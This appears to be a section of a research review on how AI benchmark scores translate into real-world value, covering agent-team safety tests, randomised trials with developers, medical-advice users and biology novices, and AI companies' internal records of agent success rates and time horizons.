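Mythos Preview's 59-point loss means it missed about 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis, but it had the smallest loss on the recommender. A third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, showed a clear loss for Opus 4.1, some loss for Opus 4.7 and smaller losses for the other models. Neither a model's single-agent score nor its team score on one of these tasks would have predicted its team score on another.

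Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Programmers who each owned one part were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, the average difference between single agents and teams was 24 points. It fell to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether anyone in a run had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

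That analysis is weaker evidence than a direct experiment. The AI model that recorded these behaviours from the transcripts had been given the number of patients each program missed. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but this information could still have influenced what it looked for. On the recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the loss only for Opus 4.7.

The attempted fixes are better evidence, because the researchers changed the team and measured the effect. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the sepsis score by an average of 26 points. A safety document that the manager wrote at the start raised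 it by 15, apparently by making everyone more cautious. The two together added 32 points and were the most reliable remedy, although Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below the single agent on the recommender.

All the models were Anthropic's, and no patients were involved. The two goals could not both be met, so a lower safety score came with lower costs, and the researchers had to treat the single agent's compromise as the right one. A hospital might prefer a different balance, but it would still want to know that dividing the work among agents can shift the balance without anyone deciding to.

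### What remains artificial

Tests built from paid jobs use work that someone wanted enough to pay for, which removes a common doubt about benchmarks. Paid jobs also make tests harder in ways that resemble real work, as the longer and stricter tasks of FrontierCode 2.0 did for programming. But the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require contact with the client. A freelancer can ask what a vague brief means, show the client a draft and correct it. The index doesn't measure how well an agent handles such exchanges, which the shopkeeper in Project Vend handled badly. Someone else has also already decided what to make, so the index doesn't test whether an agent can choose what would be useful. Models were weak at this in METR's judgement tasks.

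Freelancers chose which past work to sell to the researchers and presumably left out their failures. Projects that a client cancelled or disputed would also rarely make good samples. The professional's version of each job therefore sets a high standard, and a second freelancer with the same brief might often fall short of it, just as maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. An automation rate of 41.3% does not mean 41.3% of what a typical freelancer would achieve.

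Cost affects how useful a score is. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 15.8% of the time and each attempt uses the full $150, this saves money only on projects that would otherwise cost more than about $950 (150/0.158), even if checking the work is free. At a 41.3% success rate and the same spending, the threshold falls to about $363, still well above the median price of $200. Many runs will cost less than the $150 limit, which lowers the threshold, but checking a 3D model or a video takes a skilled person's time, which raises it. Patwardhan and colleagues examined a similar arrangement for GDPval, including the time an expert spends on review, and found that it could save time and money.

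*READY or Not* (2026) builds this calculation into the test. Given a business process, a required level of reliability and several possible rules for human oversight, it finds the cheapest rule that meets the requirement and checks it on new cases. Agents with nearly the same success rate when working alone can need quite different amounts of supervision. A person may need to check only a few results from an agent whose failures are easy to recognise, but every file from one that produces convincing fakes, like the bathroom picture.

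## Randomised experiments with people using AI

In the tests built from paid jobs, an agent does the whole job and judges see only the result. In much everyday use of AI, a person such as a programmer or a patient asks for help, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. The benefit is the difference between what that person achieves with the AI and what they would have achieved without it, and testing the model alone doesn't measure either one.

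The same person can't do a task for the first time both with and without AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is unreliable, because the two groups may differ in skill or take on different work. Randomly assigning access to AI makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from that access. The difference includes the effects of everything people do with the access, such as asking bad questions, ignoring good answers and spending time checking the output. The participants may still be atypical, so a sound result for one group may not hold for another.

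### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial of this kind, which ran from February to June 2025. The participants were 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

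The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Some other studies count lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They misjudged AI's effect even though their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it).

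The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. But they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it, and they were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

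Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the code was large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. They call this analysis speculative, but it fits METR's review of patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for tasks from the same trial, in which no patch was ready to merge.

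These explanations also suggest that the result might not apply to programmers who are new to a project or starting one from scratch, because they have less of an advantage over the AI. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which AI sped up the writing of a very basic web server by 56%. That task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the model's training data, so it favours the AI about as much as METR's setting favoured the human.

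### The follow-up and its missing data

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
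| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not show that AI saved any time. METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit, because some of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most never entered the trial.

The problem began with recruitment, as a growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have to do about half of their tasks without AI. Those who refused tended to expect the most from AI, so if they were right, the trial lost the people who would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline.

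The developers who did take part chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial records a drop from 80 hours to 76, a saving of 5%.

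More tasks were lost after random assignment, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI. One developer finished none of them. If developers abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest without AI, the measured average time without AI is too low, and the benefit of AI is underestimated.

Agents also make working time hard to record. A developer might start an agent, do something unrelated for 40 minutes, and then spend 20 minutes checking the result. The task needed 20 minutes of the developer's attention, but a record that runs from start to finish shows 60, which makes AI look slower than it is. A developer could also make AI look too good by forgetting to log some of the checking. Counting the waiting time seems the easier mistake, but METR says only that these records are unreliable.

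The size of the bias is unknown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a forum post, reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%, with 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose these values to favour a large effect, but the estimate may still be too low if AI would have saved much more time on the missing tasks. Cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 saves 90% of the time, whereas TFD's estimate for the developer who gained most was 25%.

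METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so in interviews, but it calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

### Medical advice for the public

In METR's first trial, the developers had information about their projects that the AI lacked. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 people in the UK in which the AI instead had medical knowledge that the participants lacked. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions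 they had considered.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
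|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

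The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded at most about 48% of the time. All four groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

The top three rows of the table show where information was lost. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the necessary details. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later.

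Accuracy fell by more than 30 further percentage points between the conversation and the user's final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. That is only slightly better than choosing from the chatbot's suggestions at random, so users apparently had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

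The models also made their own mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so perfect communication would not have made them safe to rely on.

Neither benchmark questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For some scenarios, models scored above 80% on the related questions while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real users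 did, and they did well on different scenarios from the real users. They were also unrealistically uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

The participants were not ill. Someone in pain may describe their own symptoms better than they would describe those in a written scenario, or may be too frightened to describe them well. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people can easily look up, and a chatbot might help more with a rare disease.

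### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI developers and governments rely partly on benchmarks to judge the risk that models could help untrained people make biological weapons. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores mean that AI helps novices do more in a real laboratory.

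The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks represented parts of the process for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received the goals but no instructions on how to reach them. The 76 people randomly assigned to one group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the 77 in the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

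The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a huge benefit from these models but weak evidence of no benefit.

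Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were each reached by a larger share of the AI group. When they combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned analysis.

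Records of how participants used the models help explain the results. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were no more likely to be correct. Heavier use of AI did not predict success in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

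Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight benchmarks of biology questions and programming problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where that comparison was possible.

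The two studies used models of similar age, so the models are unlikely to explain why one study found a fourfold gain and the other a gain of perhaps 1.4 times. A more likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' participants only had to produce an answer, which a model can supply directly, while Hong and colleagues' participants had to keep cells alive. But the studies used different tasks and measures, and Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants. Ten of them alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so assignment was only partly random.

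### Felt and measured benefit

Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. One possible reason is that AI makes work easier without making it faster. Some developers said using it took less effort, which would be a benefit even if the work took longer.

People still report much larger gains than trials have measured. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The late-2025 estimate for returning developers was an 18% cut in time, or 1.2 times as fast, and the most favourable end of its interval was 1.6 times as fast. Newer tools and the missing tasks could explain part of the difference. The survey also had a selection effect, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

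METR distinguished speed from value in its survey. AI may let a researcher build an interactive dashboard much faster than by hand, but the dashboard may add little to the project. When METR asked respondents how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answers to three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times. These estimates may also be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

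In the biology trial, experience with AI made people less impressed by it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The developers in METR's trial had used AI for many hours and still overestimated how much it helped them, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it. Novices in the biology trial had clearer feedback because they could see when their cells died.

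Experts also overestimated how much AI would help. Economists predicted that it would cut the developers' time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. For the biology trial, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters expected AI to raise completion of the core tasks from 12% to 27%. Yet Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts found that experts and superforecasters had mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. The forecasts came from different groups answering different questions, but they suggest that people can underestimate models' benchmark scores while overestimating how much the models will help.

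### Where the benefit is lost

The three trials lost the benefit in different places.

| | Programmers, early 2025 | Medical advice | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on the model alone | No patch ready to merge | Names a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases | Better than 94% of virologists on a benchmark |
| People with AI | 119 minutes | Under 34.5% | 5.2% |
| People without AI | 100 minutes | At most about 48% | 6.6% |
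| Main source of loss | Faults in the model's work | The exchange between user and model | Hands-on skill and wrong advice on cloning |

In programming, much of the loss arose because the model's code needed so much checking and repair that an expert was often better off working alone. The developers' optimism added to the loss because it kept them using the model. A more reliable model should reduce this loss directly.

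In the medical trial, users would have done far better by giving the chatbot the whole scenario and copying its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that in biology, too, models working alone often outperformed novices who used them. Giving the medical models more knowledge could hardly help with naming conditions, since they could already do that when they had all the facts. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms and clearly recommended one course of action might help a great deal. Doctors ask such questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

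In the laboratory trial, some performance is also lost because written advice cannot fully replace manual skill. Even with correct instructions, a person needs practice to keep cells free of contamination or to notice when they are unhealthy. Better models should make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences, but their effect on manual skill is harder to predict.

A benchmark score can overstate the benefit of AI much more for some users than for others, depending on who they are and what they still have to do themselves. The medical and biology trials tested people with little expertise, and experts might have asked better questions and rejected more of the bad advice. In METR's trial, expertise reduced the benefit because the developers were already quick without AI.

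### How trials age

Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, almost 16 months later. By METR's estimate of a 131-day doubling time for 2023 to 2025, time horizons on software tasks grew about 13-fold in that interval. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and GPT-5 came out during the trial, six weeks after it started. METR published its first developer trial within weeks, but began the follow-up a month later because the tools had already changed.

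A trial's age matters most when the model itself caused the shortfall in performance. The 19% slowdown is the most outdated of these results and does not show what programmers gain from AI in late 2026. The medical result may have aged less, because the models already had enough medical knowledge in 2024 and the problem was in their conversations with users. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users would do better. Finding out would require another trial with human users.

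Trials also become harder to run as AI improves. The more time AI saves, the more it costs to pay people to work without it, and the fewer of them agree. METR has suggested running shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same task so that nobody can withhold tasks where AI helps most. Assigning each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none would remove much of the reason to withhold tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

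METR avoided the problem in a November 2026 pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This suggests that better models can still bring large gains to their users. But the study used a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind on which AI tends to do best. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helped.

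*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found no such gain in everyday programming. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Fable 5, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The study treated the 19-day suspension as a natural experiment, in which an outside event roughly stands in for random assignment, and compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who never used the model. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

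That measure had little room to improve, because the Fable 5 users already had 92.7% of their changes merged before the model came out. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, 95% were merged by the same developer who wrote them, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. This is a much less demanding test than the independent review in METR's maintainer study. Hua also compared developers who upgraded to other new models in 2026 with developers who did not switch. Those who upgraded merged 2.4% more changes a week, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

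The weekly count has no ceiling, so it is better evidence that the upgrades did not greatly increase output. However, those developers chose when to upgrade, and the measure counts a corrected typo the same as a major new feature. If a better model let people attempt harder work, or finish the same work sooner and stop, the number of merged changes would stay the same. Hua's results and METR's 1.8-fold speed-up are therefore compatible, and the data cannot show how much of the time saved on a well-defined task leads to more valuable work.

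## Records of AI agents at work inside AI companies

Companies that develop AI agents also use them for their own research, and they keep records of what employees ask the agents to do. These records cover real work and are available within weeks. Nobody has to give up AI, which avoids the recruitment problem in METR's second trial. But the records have no comparison group, and employees choose which tasks to delegate. The records can show how often agents finish those tasks, but not how much they speed up the company's research.

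### How OpenAI judged its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) covers tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI agent, which OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks.

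An automated judge can be much too lenient. The Center for AI Safety's judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did. OpenAI reduced this risk by counting only tasks for which it could find a true outcome to check against. That rule probably favours tasks with clear outcomes, since it is easier to tell whether an experiment ran or crashed than whether a plan was good.

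OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up published on 18 November, extended the records to October with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
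| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. A task's length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will finish it. Monitoring may be easier because the agent has a narrow question to answer and gets fresh data throughout.

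In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with agents finishing fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, because the definition allows for human direction and does not require agents to succeed consistently.

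### Work done with human help

The unaided rate omits the many tasks that agents completed with human help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was also true in March, when agents finished 13% of such tasks alone, more than 26% succeeded in total. This estimate is rough because the two reports used different methods. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, describes the 25% rate on inference code as a 75% failure rate, but some of that 75% may have succeeded with help.

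Researchers may intervene because the agent made a mistake, because they left something out of the request, or because they had a better idea halfway through. A researcher who can correct an agent later has little reason to write a complete brief at the start, whereas a benchmark task has to include everything from the beginning. How often an agent succeeds without help at work therefore depends partly on how well people describe their tasks, and this rate can be lower than its benchmark score even if the agent is equally able in both settings.

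According to Decrypt, about 88% of Google's code changes in October still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that agents were automating some parts of AI research while people stayed involved.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The measure gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

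| Company | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated 2–4 hour tasks that agents finished without human intervention | 46% |
| Google | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution | about 12% |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led under supervision | 26% |

These figures do not show which company's agents are best because the companies count different work. OpenAI's rate is a share of only the tasks that someone chose to delegate, while Google's is a share of code changes of every size. Anthropic counts supervised work even when the supervisor stepped in, which OpenAI's unaided rate would exclude.

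### Signs of usefulness

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. These totals count unsuccessful agent work the same as successful work. EconoTimes notes that part of the increase in spending may come from a shift to more expensive models.

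Requests for human help are more informative. OpenAI found that researchers were posting less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and it knew of no other human-run channel where those requests had moved. Attendance also fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers had no reason to stop asking colleagues unless they were getting answers elsewhere, so this is good evidence that agents are useful for troubleshooting.

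In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This shows how much they value the agents, but METR's first trial found that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. The researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

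### From success rates to a time horizon

The four success rates by task length are enough to draw METR's curve for each month. On that curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. A reasonable task length for each band is its geometric midpoint, which is √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.83 hours for the 2–4 hour band and √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66 hours for the 4–8 hour band.

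In March the odds were 0.299 (0.23/0.77) at 2.83 hours and 0.149 (0.13/0.87) at 5.66 hours. Doubling the length halved the odds, so β was 1. The 50% horizon was then 2.83 × 0.299 hours, or about 51 minutes, and the 80% horizon was a quarter of that.

In October the odds were 0.852 and 0.538. Doubling the task length divided the odds by only 1.58, so β was log₂ 1.58, or 0.66. The 50% horizon was 2.83 × 0.852^(1/0.66), or about 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon was that figure multiplied by (1/4)^(1/0.66), or about 16 minutes.

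| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely moved because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the curve, and on a flatter curve a task must be much shorter before success reaches 80%.

This is an illustration rather than a measurement. A curve with two unknowns can always be made to pass exactly through two points, so the fit does not test whether the curve has the right shape. The 50% horizon for October is fairly secure because it is close to an observed rate, 46% at 2.83 hours. The 80% horizon is less secure because it is about a tenth as long, far outside the two bands.

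The published rates are rounded, so a rate of 35% could be anything from 34.5% to 35.5%. Rounding alone means the 80% horizon could have been anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 minutes in October, so it may have shrunk or more than doubled. The 50% horizon rose regardless of rounding, from between 43 and 58 minutes in March to between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in October.

Success rates on shorter tasks would test the curve directly. The curve predicts October success rates of about 57% on tasks of one to two hours and 68% on tasks of 30 to 60 minutes. If the true rates were much higher, the 80% horizon would be longer than 16 minutes.

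### Naam's comparison with test-based horizons

The technology writer Naam argued on 21 November that such records contradict influential forecasts of AI progress. He compared the horizons in the companies' records with those METR's tests would give, as estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

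Those ratios compare each company's records with the index scores of the models involved. Naam also gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare the companies' records with the estimated horizon of the best model available on 1 September (26.7 hours). Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the two-band curve, though both depend on OpenAI's own estimates.

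The lower ratios measure the transfer gap better, because a ratio of 133 combines the difference between tests and work with any difference between OpenAI's models and the best model elsewhere. That ratio is relevant to forecasts of the whole field, but it would mislead a customer who wanted to know how much to discount a particular model's test score.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predict. He attributes the gap to the fact that benchmarks must be graded automatically, and credits METR with trying to correct this, most recently in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

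### Objections to the comparison

One of the objections Naam lists is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. The figure of 33 depends on this index, and an error in converting index scores to horizons would change the ratios directly. But a gap also appears in a comparison with a horizon that METR measured. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks. Fourteen months later, by the two-band curve, OpenAI's far newer agents had reached only 2.2 hours at 50% and 16 minutes at 80% in their daily work.

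Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of the other companies, in which case records from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents do at work. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed gives this some support. Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls Anthropic's redaction of METR's strongest evidence irresponsible.

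Even if Anthropic had better models, that would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because these compare OpenAI's and Google's models at work with the same models' test results. Better Claude models would probably have longer horizons both on tests and at work, and the ratio between the two could be larger or smaller than OpenAI's. Claude's 26% share of the work is not enough to determine which, because it does not measure how often Claude succeeds on tasks of a given length.

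The objection that some delegated tasks are impossible is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to find an effect that does not exist, or to repair a system it has no permission to change. Skilled people have completed most of the tasks in METR's suite, but nobody checks whether delegated work is possible before an agent attempts it. If more than 20% of tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any length.

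If a fixed share of OpenAI's delegated tasks was impossible, dividing each success rate by the share that was possible gives the success rate on the possible tasks. With 30% impossible, for example, October's rates of 46% and 35% become 66% and 50%. The table shows how this adjustment changes the two-band curve.

| Share of tasks that were impossible | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
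|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 65 minutes to 3.5 hours | 4.1 months | 17 to 34 minutes | 7.3 months |
| 30% | 89 minutes to 5.7 hours | 3.6 months | 25 to 78 minutes | 4.3 months |

The true share of broken tasks is unknown, and 30% may be too high. But OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, even though people had prepared them for publication. Correcting for a 30% share makes the 80% horizon for October almost five times as long, and most of its apparent stagnation disappears. The same correction would reduce a ratio of 33 to about 7.

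Errors in the time estimates have a similar effect. If some tasks in the longer band would take a person one hour and some in the shorter band would take ten, the two bands will have more similar success rates than they should, making the curve too flat and the 80% horizon too short. This would exaggerate the ratio in any one month, but it would not explain why the curve became flatter between March and October unless the estimates also became less accurate.

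### A delay or a slower trend

If the ratio is constant, even at 33, performance at work trails test performance by a fixed time, as in the earlier example with a ratio of eight. Suppose test-based horizons double every D months and are always G times as long as horizons at work. Horizons at work are then log₂ G doublings behind, which is a delay of D × log₂ G months.

METR's November estimate of D is about 3.6 months. Since log₂ 33 is 5.04, a ratio of 33 corresponds to a delay of 5.04 × 3.6, or about 18 months. Because the logarithm grows slowly, even large errors in the ratio change the delay only modestly.

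| Ratio of test horizon to work horizon | Doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.8 | 10 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | 15 months |
| 33 | 5.0 | 18 months |
| 41 | 5.4 | 19 months |
| 133 | 7.1 | 25 months |

The ratio of 18 is the 50% horizon reported for recent models in November, a working week or about 40 hours, divided by the 2.2 hours that the two-band curve gives for OpenAI's agents at work. The implied delay of 15 months agrees well with the GPT-5 comparison, in which agents at work, 14 months after GPT-5's release, had a 50% horizon similar to that model's. The agreement may be partly luck, because METR measured GPT-5 on an older set of tasks, and its revised set gives the model a 55% longer horizon.

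A growing ratio means that horizons are growing more slowly at work than on tests, and that the delay is lengthening. If horizons double every 3.6 months on tests and every 5 months at work, the delay grows by 1 − 3.6/5, or 0.28 months, every month. Over two years, horizons would grow about 100-fold on tests and about 28-fold at work. If the 80% horizon really takes 19 months to double, it would grow only 2.4-fold over the same two years, and a company that needs reliable agents would have a long wait.

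### Why the records cannot yet settle the question

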